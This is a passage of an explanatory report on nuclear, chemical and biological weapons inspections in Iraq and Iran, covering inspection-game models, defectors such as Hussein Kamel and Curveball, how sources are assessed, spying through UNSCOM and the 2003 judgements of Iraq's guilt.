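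Opponents of the deal contrasted the 24 days with the "anytime, anywhere" inspections they had wanted. Olli Heinonen, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, warned that Iran could clean up small-scale work in that time. This was most plausible for work that involves no uranium, such as testing explosives or designing a bomb on a computer. The 24 days also did not begin until the IAEA had asked Iran about the site, so Iran would know well beforehand which site was under suspicion.

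Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, replied that Iran could not remove all traces of uranium in 24 days. The record in Iran supports him. Uranium particles remained at Kalaye Electric after months of renovation. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin and another undeclared site for about seven months, but the inspectors still found uranium particles at both, even though the IAEA believed the work at Varamin had ended in 2003. Supporters also pointed out that the Additional Protocol's 24-hour notice still applied. The new procedure added a time limit for cases in which Iran objected, which previously had none.

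Both sides were largely right, because they were talking about different kinds of work. A delay of 24 days does little to help hide an enrichment plant, which is hard to move and leaves lasting traces, but it could easily help hide a laboratory with a few computers and some explosives. Making the fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so the procedure was strongest against the work that mattered most. The IAEA is not publicly known to have ever started the 24-day process.

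### How often inspectors need to come

A simple calculation shows how much leaks and delays weaken deterrence. Suppose a state gains b if it cheats and escapes detection, loses c if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing if it complies. Inspectors visit with probability q, and a visit exposes the violation with probability s, so the chance of being caught is q × s. On average, cheating is worth (1 − qs)b − qsc. The state has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which means:

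q × s ≥ b/(b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 4, the right-hand side is 0.2. When a visit has an 80 per cent chance of exposing the violation (s = 0.8), inspectors need to visit with a probability of only 0.25. If tip-offs reduce s to 0.2, they have to visit every time, and if s falls any lower, even that is not enough.

Even imperfect spying can do this much damage. Suppose that visits the state knows about in advance never find anything, while real surprises succeed 80 per cent of the time. If half the visits leak, s, the overall chance that a visit succeeds, drops to 0.4, and inspectors have to come twice as often. If three in four leak, s is 0.2. An agency in that position might gain more from finding the spy in its office than from doubling its staff.

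The formula applies only if the state lets inspectors in. If it can turn them away and keep what it has hidden, it faces only the penalty for refusing. When b is 1 and that penalty is 0.5, the state gains more than it loses even if inspectors arrive every time. Iraq was often in this position after 1992, because turning inspectors away usually led to a condemnation from the Security Council and another round of talks.

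The formula also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If each visit to an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a false accusation that carries the same penalty, complying becomes less attractive. With s at 0.8, the probability of a visit must then be about 0.28 instead of 0.25 to deter cheating. With s at 0.2, inspectors can no longer deter cheating at all. The formula also doesn't account for states with many sites or for how hard it is to put a number on what a government would gain from a bomb.

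Mathematicians have studied richer versions, called inspection games, since the early 1960s. Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed how inspectors should spread a limited number of visits over time. In the smallest case, inspectors have one visit in two months. The state needs one month to cheat and can see whether the visit has already happened. It gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if the visit catches it.

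If inspectors always made their one visit in the first month, the state would wait and cheat in the second. Their best plan is to come in the first month with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. A state that cheats at once then loses 1 a third of the time and gains 1 the rest of the time, an average gain of one third. If the state waits, a third of the time the visit is already over by the second month, and it cheats freely and gains 1. Otherwise it knows the inspectors are still to come and does nothing, so its average gain is also one third. Any other probability would let the state do better. UNSCOM's "sanctuaries in time" were the same problem on a larger scale, because once inspectors have used up a visit, the state knows it is safer for a while.

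In 1966 the Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler showed that inspectors can do better if they commit publicly to how likely they are to visit, while keeping the dates secret. The inspected state then knows in advance that cheating is not worth the risk. UNSCOM could not make this commitment because it depended on the Security Council to gain access to sites.

There is some evidence that inspections deterred Iraq. UNMOVIC reports that Kamel and other senior Iraqis said so in interviews, and that Iraq halted its secret missile projects of 1992 and 1993 once monitoring was fully working. It also says Iraq pursued banned missile work again only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were away. That is too strong, because Iraq was still trying to buy banned guidance equipment in 1995. Sanctions also made it harder for Iraq to rebuild, so inspections were not the only restraint. But sanctions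 remained in force after the inspectors left in 1998, and Iraq still resumed work on longer-range missiles.

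## Defectors, informants and foreign intelligence

Tucker points out that the right to go anywhere in Iraq is useful only to inspectors who know where to go. In 1991 the engineer who had defected from Iraq's calutron programme gave them that kind of help. His account explained the saucer-shaped objects that American analysts had already photographed, and without those photographs it would have been one man's odd story about an obsolete technology. The IAEA team that chased the trucks at Fallujah that June also knew from his account what to look for.

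Most later informants were harder to check. Some had seen only part of what they described, and one of the most influential had made up his story.

### Questioning exiles

In its early years UNSCOM mostly received informants' accounts second-hand. Governments interviewed Iraqis who had left the country and passed on what they chose. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin, 2000), UNSCOM's American deputy chairman explained why he wanted its own experts to question the exiles. He thought they would ask better questions because they had been inside the factories. If an exile said he had worked at a certain plant, the experts asked him to describe it and name his colleagues. They already knew many of the answers, so an impostor, or someone Iraq had sent to mislead them, would have had trouble deceiving them.

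UNSCOM first sought information from a defector in February 1995, when Duelfer and two colleagues travelled to northern Iraq to meet Wafiq al-Samarra'i, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence. He gave them reason to think Iraq was hiding a good deal, especially about VX. He had not seen all of it himself, but he had seen the kinds of papers that officials wrote just after the 1991 war to list what Iraq still had. UNSCOM therefore learned which documents to ask for.

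Israel began helping UNSCOM in March 1994, when experts from the two sides first met in New York. The Israelis had studied the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel in 1991. They also knew how Iraq's security services were organised, which UNSCOM had not yet tried to find out. Other governments were less forthcoming. Some members of the Security Council complained that the inspectors were too slow, but refused to say what they themselves had supplied to Iraq.

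Duelfer said that by 1995 UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government did, including his own. Iraqi officials found this hard to believe. Inspectors had asked them almost nothing about biological weapons between 1991 and 1993, and the officials assumed that Washington knew about the programme and was holding back to prolong the sanctions. In fact, UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994.

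When an informant was right about a hiding place, Iraqi guards often kept the inspectors out, and the Security Council heard of another refusal. Duelfer complained that Council members wanted proof, such as an actual Scud, and that an exile's testimony could not provide it.

### Hussein Kamel

Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of an official British investigation of the 2003 war. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan on 8 August. American politicians later credited him with forcing Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons, but the dates support only part of that claim.

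Duelfer told Sutterlin that the July admission was part of a bargain. UNSCOM already had strong evidence from Iraq's purchases of growth medium. Tariq Aziz offered to satisfy the inspectors on biology if Ekéus first gave Iraq a good report on missiles and chemical weapons. Ekéus's June report was positive enough for Iraq, though Duelfer and others at UNSCOM objected to it. Iraq then invited Ekéus to Baghdad and admitted making biological agents, but said it had never put them into weapons and had destroyed them before the war.

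Iraq abandoned that second story after Kamel fled. The Iraqi government did not know what he would tell the inspectors, so it hurried to tell them first. Ekéus was back in Baghdad by mid-August, and officials admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August they took him to the chicken farm, where the crates held more than half a million pages of documents. Ekéus interviewed Kamel two days later. Duelfer thought Iraq's reaction to the defection taught UNSCOM more than Kamel did.

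UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the interview, which lasted about three hours on the evening of 22 August in Amman. Kamel spoke Arabic, and an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court translated. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA asked about nuclear work, and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile expert, asked many of the other questions and took the notes. The record is therefore a summary of a translation and is rough in places.

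On nuclear weapons, Kamel confirmed that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya. Iraq had described the centrifuge work to the IAEA in detail but insisted that it had taken place at Tuwaitha. Zifferero could not understand why anyone would admit to a project but lie about its location. Kamel said that hiding sites was simply the policy. He said the nuclear work had stopped but the blueprints still existed on microfiche.

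His account of the missiles was similar. He said Iraq had none left but had kept the drawings and the moulds for making more. He also said the Special Republican Guard was hiding two Russian launchers, one of them in pieces, in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel answered that this was the first step towards producing missiles again. Major Izzadin al-Majid, whose villa Iraq had used to store missile machinery, joined the meeting and said that two moulds had been on his farm until 1992. Kamel added that weapons industry staff had been told to take documents home, and predicted "a new war of searches".

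According to the note, he also said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself.

The inspectors had reasons to be careful with what Kamel told them. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then moments later said it had done so before the inspectors came. Some of his other answers only confirmed what the questioner had just suggested. When asked whether there had been biological missile warheads, he said there had been very few. Ekéus suggested 25, which was Iraq's own figure, and Kamel agreed.

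Kamel also denied that Iraq had run a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, although Iraq had told the IAEA about it. He had been in charge of the weapons programmes, so he may have wanted to play down his part in the most dangerous of them. He dismissed as "jokes" the claims that he had been responsible for hiding the programmes, that he was a CIA agent and that the documents had been hidden on his farm. In *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview for Time magazine, he told Fischer that he had defected for the good of his country. Fischer thought he was almost certainly lying when he denied having met CIA officials.

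Kamel could also help inspectors reject bad evidence. Zifferero showed him the first page of a supposed letter to Kamel about the nuclear programme, which the IAEA had received by fax in April 1995. Kamel said it was full of mistakes and that no one would have written to him in such detail. Zifferero replied that the IAEA had also concluded it was a fake.

Governments made selective use of what Kamel said. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the latest UNSCOM and IAEA reports took account of his useful information (Hansard, 1995). According to Democracy Now!, President George W. Bush brought up Kamel's defection in a televised speech on the threat from Iraq on 7 October 2002. The public did not learn that Kamel had said the weapons were gone until Newsweek obtained the record of the interview and reported it in an issue dated 3 March 2003, as FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq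 Said Weapons Were Destroyed* describes. A CIA spokesman denied the story. The full text came out within days, and the invasion began about three weeks later. Kamel could not be asked about it, because gunmen had killed him soon after he went back to Iraq in 1996.

Newsweek's sources gave two reasons why the inspectors had kept quiet. Saddam did not know how much Kamel had revealed, and the inspectors hoped to bluff him into revealing more. Iraq had also never produced documents proving it had destroyed the weapons. Both reasons made sense in 1995. UNSCOM had just learned that Iraq had deceived it for four years, and it found gaps in the farm documents that suggested Iraq was withholding other documents.

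The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Kamel was right about the chemical and biological stocks. UNSCOM could not have closed its files on his word alone, but his statement was evidence from the man best placed to know. Officials who trusted him on what Iraq had hidden should also have told the public he had said the weapons no longer existed.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer asked for asylum in Germany and told its foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. He said Iraq had begun the project in 1995 to evade inspectors, and that one unit had started production in 1997. He also claimed to have been present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998. American officials knew him only by a code name, Curveball.

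The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to talk to them and did not speak English. It sent its information to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's spy service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The agency distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 but did not try to find out whether he was honest. Its officials thought their job was to pass the reports on, and left analysts elsewhere to decide whether to believe him. Those analysts could judge only that the factories he described were technically possible.

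There were many warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 an American official was allowed to meet him to check for signs that he had been exposed to a germ agent or vaccinated against one. The check was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball was badly hung-over and spoke excellent English. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path the germ trailers supposedly took. CIA analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another service said that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

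That autumn a CIA division chief asked a BND representative over lunch whether the Americans could finally meet the source. The representative said that a meeting would be a waste of time, that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up, and that the BND would deny saying so. At about the same time, in October 2002, the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The claim about mobile factories was central to that judgement. The Los Angeles Times quotes an analyst as saying that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons was based on their confidence about biological ones.

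CIA officers argued about Curveball in December. The group chief who dealt with the BND said that nobody had properly checked him, that his story had improved over time and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. The analyst who specialised in Iraqi biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and her view prevailed.

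The supporting evidence was weak. Three other people had mentioned mobile factories, each in a single report. The Pentagon agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it. Another took back his story in 2003.

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that official American investigations traced this claim mainly to Curveball. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, before the speech. McLaughlin denies knowing then that the source was probably a fabricator and says he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known.

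German officials blame the Americans. Five of them told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the United States that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. This is hard to reconcile with the story of the fatal accident, though his account may have varied. The BND's own record was also mixed, since in December 2002 it had agreed that the Americans could use his information in public as long as they protected him.

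Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the site near Baghdad where Curveball said the trailers had been. They found no sign of germ production, and a wall at the site did not fit his account. After the invasion, American investigators learned that he had lost his job there in 1995 and had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA was not allowed to question him until March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the CIA withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he said publicly he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

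### Four tests of a source

Curveball's hundred reports should have counted as no more than one source, because they all came from him. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that mobile factories exist. An informant would report them 80 per cent of the time if they did exist and 20 per cent of the time if they did not, so his report raises the chance to 50 per cent. A second, equally reliable informant who knows nothing of the first raises it to 80 per cent. If the second informant is only repeating the first one's story, or if the second report comes from the same man, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

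The value of independent corroboration depends partly on what the second source confirms. CIA analysts were reassured by evidence that buildings stood where Curveball had said they did. This showed that he had been to the site, which any former employee could have proved, but it was not evidence about biological weapons.

An informant's motive also changes the calculation. If he expects a reward for the story and would tell it 80 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, hearing it should leave the analyst's estimate unchanged at 20 per cent. A statement from someone with a motive to lie may still be true, but it can be worthless as evidence. The analyst should ask what the person would have said if the opposite were true. Kamel wanted Saddam overthrown and had just revealed hidden launchers and blueprints, so if Iraq had kept a stock of weapons, he had some reason to reveal that too.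 But he may also have hoped to return to power in Baghdad, in which case he would have wanted the sanctions lifted.

Checking a source's access means finding out how he came to know what he reports. Samarra'i had seen lists of weapons but not all the weapons, so he was more reliable on what the records contained than on what was in storage. Kamel had ordered weapons destroyed but may not have seen the orders carried out. Nobody established whether Curveball was even in Iraq when the events he described took place. His former managers could have said whether he was, but they were in Iraq, where no inspectors worked from the end of 1998 until November 2002.

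The last test is whether the source says anything that inspectors can check on the ground. The calutron engineer described equipment that inspectors could look for. Curveball described a route for trailers that turned out to be blocked by a wall, and analysts defended his story by supposing that the wall was a trick. Iraq had used such tricks, so this was plausible. But if analysts can explain away any failed prediction as deception, checking a source's predictions can't show that he is wrong.

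### Iran: an exile group, a laptop and an archive

The people who exposed Iran's enrichment programme would have seemed unreliable if judged by their motives. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The council was the political wing of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed exile group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government and that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. The council said it had learned of the sites from its own people inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information.

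None of this mattered much once others could look at the sites. The group had described Natanz vaguely as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite pictures and concluded that Iran was probably building a centrifuge plant there. The IAEA had asked to visit in the autumn, and Iran admitted the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, on 21 February 2003. He saw a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges in place and a far larger plant under construction.

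The group was right about Natanz, but it was not a reliable source. In 2015 it claimed to have found another secret enrichment site, in Tehran, and showed a photograph of a heavy shielded door supposedly inside. Outside researchers found the same picture on a company's website. The IAEA had to judge each of the group's claims separately.

The International Atomic Energy Agency found it harder to verify documents that the United States showed its officials in Vienna in 2005. The Americans said the documents came from a laptop taken out of Iran. The documents described three projects: a small plant for converting uranium, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's nose so it could carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. A forger can produce a convincing file, and inspectors had no site like Natanz that they could visit to check the claims.

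The IAEA checked the documents against all the other evidence it could find. By 2011 it had information from more than ten governments, purchase records, interviews with a member of Khan's smuggling network and the results of its own inspections, and it judged the information credible overall. Iran denied any work on weapons, but its answers supported parts of the documents. It confirmed that some of the people and organisations named in them were real. It also acknowledged testing detonators that fired within about a microsecond of each other, which it said had civilian and conventional military uses.

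The Americans would not let the IAEA give Iran copies of many of the papers, partly to protect their source, so Iran was asked to answer accusations based on documents it could not study. ElBaradei complained about this, and Iran used the restriction as a reason not to answer. The agency also could not always tell whether information from several governments had all come from one of them originally. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that was said to show an Iranian calculation of a nuclear explosion. Two physicists pointed out that its figures were inconsistent by a factor of about a million, a mistake that either a forger or a careless scientist could have made.

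Israel supplied much more in 2018. On the night of 31 January, its agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran, cut open safes and took about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed the material on 30 April, eight days before President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal, which Netanyahu opposed. Israel chose what to show and when, and Iran said the papers were fake.

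Unlike many of the earlier documents, the archive gave the IAEA addresses it could still visit. The agency said it took no information at face value. It compared the papers with satellite pictures and its own files, then asked for access to particular places. In 2020, inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin and at a site the IAEA calls Marivan, which gave the archive physical support that more documents could not have provided.

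The agency also remained willing to accept an innocent explanation. Iran suggested that the particles at Marivan might have come from equipment at a mine that once operated there with Soviet help. In 2023 the IAEA called this possible and said it had no more questions about the particles. It still held, based on other evidence, that Iran had tested explosives at Marivan in 2003.

The archive also contained confidential IAEA documents, which Iran had obtained and studied in the early 2000s. Iranian officials were therefore able to prepare some of their answers knowing what the inspectors already suspected.

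### What governments took in return

Governments that helped inspectors also learned from them. Duelfer told Sutterlin that "frankly, a lot" of UNSCOM's information went back to national capitals. Most of the inspectors were on loan and soon went home. In Bahrain, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway that gave the teams maps, cameras and secure rooms. Inspectors often stopped there again on the way out, and Duelfer did not doubt that their hosts learned things from them. Some of the exchange was unavoidable. For example, UNSCOM could not have Russian experts assess an Iraqi engine without letting them see it.

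The United States went much further. In January 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors had carried commercial radio scanners around Iraq in 1996 and 1997 to record the coded messages of Saddam's security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the recording and had their own use for it, because the same forces were hiding things from inspectors. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials called any other intelligence they gained a by-product.

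In March, Gellman (1999) described a second operation that he said UNSCOM had not authorised. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until March 1996 its staff drove out to collect the tapes. After that, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside the relays to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links. The links carried ordinary military traffic, which was useful for planning a war but had little to do with banned weapons.

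The sources said that the CIA had told Duelfer, but not Ekéus or his successor, Richard Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything that did not belong. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States had done was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known. According to his associates, Butler said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

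American officials had considered the risk of discrediting the inspectors and decided it was worth taking. They thought discovery was unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. The British intercepted his message.

The damage to UNSCOM was severe. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and outsiders had treated this as an excuse. According to the Arms Control Association, the January reports also said that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets in Iraq's security services for the December 1998 bombing. Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors, but it now also had a reason to keep them out even if it had nothing to hide.

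UNMOVIC drew the lesson that an inspection agency must be independent and be seen as independent. Its head, Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had earlier run the IAEA, made it a rule that governments could tell UNMOVIC where to look but would get no intelligence in return. A single official, a former Canadian intelligence officer, received the intelligence that governments sent.

The rule made it easier to defend the inspectors, but it could also worsen the intelligence they received. Intelligence services usually trade information, and a service that gets nothing back has less reason to share its best material. It also can't easily find out whether its tip was good, so its next one may be no better. The rule also couldn't be absolute, because UNMOVIC still reported to the Security Council, where the United States and Britain had seats.

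After Israel attacked in June 2025, Iranian officials similarly accused the IAEA of passing information about nuclear plants and scientists to Iran's enemies, and parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The IAEA denied the accusation. No public evidence shows that inspectors supplied targets. Israel had satellites, the stolen archive and its own agents in Iran, and the main plants had been on public maps for years.

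The charge still has some basis, because accurate inspection data would help anyone planning an attack. In June 2026 the IAEA's board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium. A truthful declaration would reveal where the uranium is, and the agency reports to a board that includes the United States, which bombed Iran in 2025. The agency's confidential reports have also often reached the press within hours. Iran may well be using the danger as an excuse to hide the material, but even a government with nothing else to hide would hesitate to disclose its location.

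## Why Iraq was judged guilty in 2003

By March 2003 UN inspectors had found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies had concluded five months earlier that Iraq had such weapons, and the American government told the public there was no doubt. The inspectors' findings turned out to be right, but they could not rule out hidden weapons at the time, largely because of what Iraq had done in the summer of 1991.

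### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

In April 1991 Hussein Kamel met senior weapons scientists to decide how Iraq should answer resolution 687. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist in Oslo who has read captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials, described the discussion in a 2023 lecture at the University of Oxford. The scientists wanted to declare everything, because they did not think Iraq could hide programmes that employed thousands of people from inspectors who could go anywhere. Kamel decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Foreigners knew a good deal about the chemical weapons and missiles Iraq had used against Iran, but much less about Iraq's nuclear and biological work.

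After the convoy chase at Fallujah that June, Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered Iraqi officials a way out by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution and could still declare the equipment. They told him Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, then admitted to one within days.

Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors did not know about. Handing them over would have shown that its first declaration was false in other areas too. Several Iraqi officials later said independently that they had feared a military attack if they admitted to more. So Iraq secretly got rid of the weapons, blowing some up, burning others and dumping chemicals in the ground.

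Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under UN supervision so that inspectors could count them. When Iraq began to admit in 1992 that it had destroyed weapons without supervision, UNSCOM had to reconstruct the numbers from wreckage. It eventually identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 long-range missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed, but this method worked badly for liquids. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no convincing evidence of the destruction.

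Excavation could confirm only part of Iraq's account of the Al-Aziziyah firing range, where it said it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), excavations early that year accounted for 104 bombs, and UNSCOM had already dug up 24. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax, and a laboratory working for UNMOVIC (2003) later matched the strain to the one Iraq had declared. These findings supported Iraq's account, but a summary by the United Nations (2003) noted that the excavations could not verify how much agent Iraq had destroyed. Nobody had measured the amount in 1991, so Iraq could not have established it in 2003 even by being completely honest.

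UNMOVIC wrote in 2007 that proving a negative is "in many cases" a "mission impossible" for an inspected country. It contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which admitted its past programme and invited inspectors to check. Like Iraq, South Africa had disarmed in secret, dismantling its bombs before it told anyone it had built them. But it then opened its plants and their operating records to the IAEA, which accepted its declaration. The IAEA could not prove that South Africa had kept nothing, but it could check the records, and South African officials had no history of lying to its inspectors about them.

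After American forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, he told his interrogators that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything from the start, he said that was a very good question but did not answer it.

### What 731 inspections found

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 until the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003. They made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA made another 237 at 148 sites.

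UNMOVIC's inspectors had far better access than UNSCOM's had in its last years. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that during the first three months Iraq had let its teams in promptly in virtually every case, and that the teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of their visits in advance. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that UNMOVIC could carry out no-notice inspections all over Iraq.

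The inspectors also visited places that foreign intelligence agencies had told them about. By mid-January, according to the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*, they had been to 13 sites that American and British agencies had listed as major concerns, and had reported no sign of revived weapons work. Blix later told reporters that UNMOVIC had gone to "a great many sites" on the basis of intelligence. It had found something at only three, and none of it related to weapons of mass destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). He did not rule out better finds. Even so, each tip was a prediction that inspectors could test, and nearly all of them failed.

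The most important finds concerned missiles. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missile, but tests showed that it could fly farther than the permitted 150 km. Arms Control Today counts 72 of them destroyed under UNMOVIC's supervision before the war. Blix reported 50 destroyed out of the 75 that Iraq had deployed, so the higher number may include missiles in storage or production. Iraq had also declared importing 131 missile engines of one type, but UNMOVIC finally counted 380. The inspectors supervised the destruction of two casting chambers that could have made motors for banned missiles.

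The inspectors made only small chemical finds, including 14 empty rocket warheads, a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas, and eight pieces of banned equipment that Iraq had reinstalled and declared. They also destroyed 14 mustard gas shells that UNSCOM had found in 1997. They found no mobile factories of the kind Curveball had invented.

UNMOVIC had much less success interviewing people than inspecting buildings. It asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists and held 14. Iraq supplied lists of people who had taken part in the secret destruction of 1991, but the inspectors left before they could question more than a handful of them. Blix (2003) also cautioned in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that fear of the government made any interview less credible.

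That June, Blix reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, apart from the missiles, but had also failed to shorten the long list of weapons and materials that remained unaccounted for. He said it had been Iraq's job to produce either the weapons or convincing evidence that they were gone, but warned the Council that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items existed. An American government news service reported his findings under a headline that the inspections had "produced little" (Aita (2003), in *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*). The headline was fair about the unaccounted-for items, but it did not reflect the more than 700 searches that had found no hidden stockpile.

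### The aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

The inspectors had specific allegations to check about Iraq's nuclear programme. The two best known were that Iraq had tried to buy tubes for centrifuges and that it had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Mohamed ElBaradei reported on both to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

A centrifuge rotor is a thin, strong tube, and Iraq had tried to import large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes 81 mm across. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. CIA analysts doubted this, partly because Iraq had asked for more exact dimensions than a rocket seemed to need. The IAEA brought in experts on making centrifuges, went through Iraq's designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and found that the specifications came from attempts to copy a rocket. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had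 set the dimensions by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies had little success, and one committee after another changed the specifications over the years.

The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. It was more guarded about magnets, which centrifuges need for their bearings. None of the magnets Iraq had declared would have worked directly in a centrifuge, but Iraq probably had the expertise to make some that would. ElBaradei promised that the agency would keep monitoring the issue.

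The uranium allegation depended on documents that several governments had given the IAEA. The documents described an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from the government of Niger and concluded that they were "not authentic". Outside experts agreed. Iraq suggested that the story might have started with an official's trip to several African countries in February 1999.

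ElBaradei concluded more broadly that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA had reported in January that its inspectors had visited every building that satellite pictures showed had been built or altered since 1998. The inspectors had also found that most of Iraq's industry had decayed since 1998. ElBaradei did not claim certainty, and he acknowledged that Iraq had bought some of the suspicious goods in breach of sanctions. But he had used records that others could check to undermine the main positive evidence for a nuclear programme.

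According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraqi officials at first thought these allegations too absurd to answer. When the IAEA raised them in early 2003, the officials investigated each one and sent in their findings, then waited in frustration for weeks while the agency checked them. ElBaradei gave his report less than two weeks before the invasion.

### What the agencies concluded and what governments claimed

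In a joint estimate in October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that the nuclear programme had been revived. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, but it accepted on other grounds that the programme had resumed.

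The agencies wrote that gaps in Iraq's accounts suggested it was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. Blix later warned against this inference.

By 2003, the agencies' view of Iraq's motives was more than a decade old. Braut-Hegghammer showed her Oxford audience a CIA document from October 1991, written after that summer's cover-up. In it, the CIA judged that Iraq was breaking the UN's resolutions more to preserve future options than out of fear of revealing past misdeeds. She thinks this judgement was sensible at the time, but that nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq's behaviour changed. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting, but this made little difference.

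American officials spoke with more certainty than the agencies did. Dick Cheney, the vice-president, said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against waiting for a smoking gun that might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. She was also making a separate argument, that waiting for better evidence was too dangerous. Both statements came before the agencies' joint estimate.

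The table sets the different judgements beside what investigators learned after the invasion.

| Subject | Inspectors, by March 2003 | American agencies, October 2002 | American leaders, early 2003 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No evidence of a revived programme | Most thought Iraq had restarted it | Bush: Iraq sought tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production" | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 |
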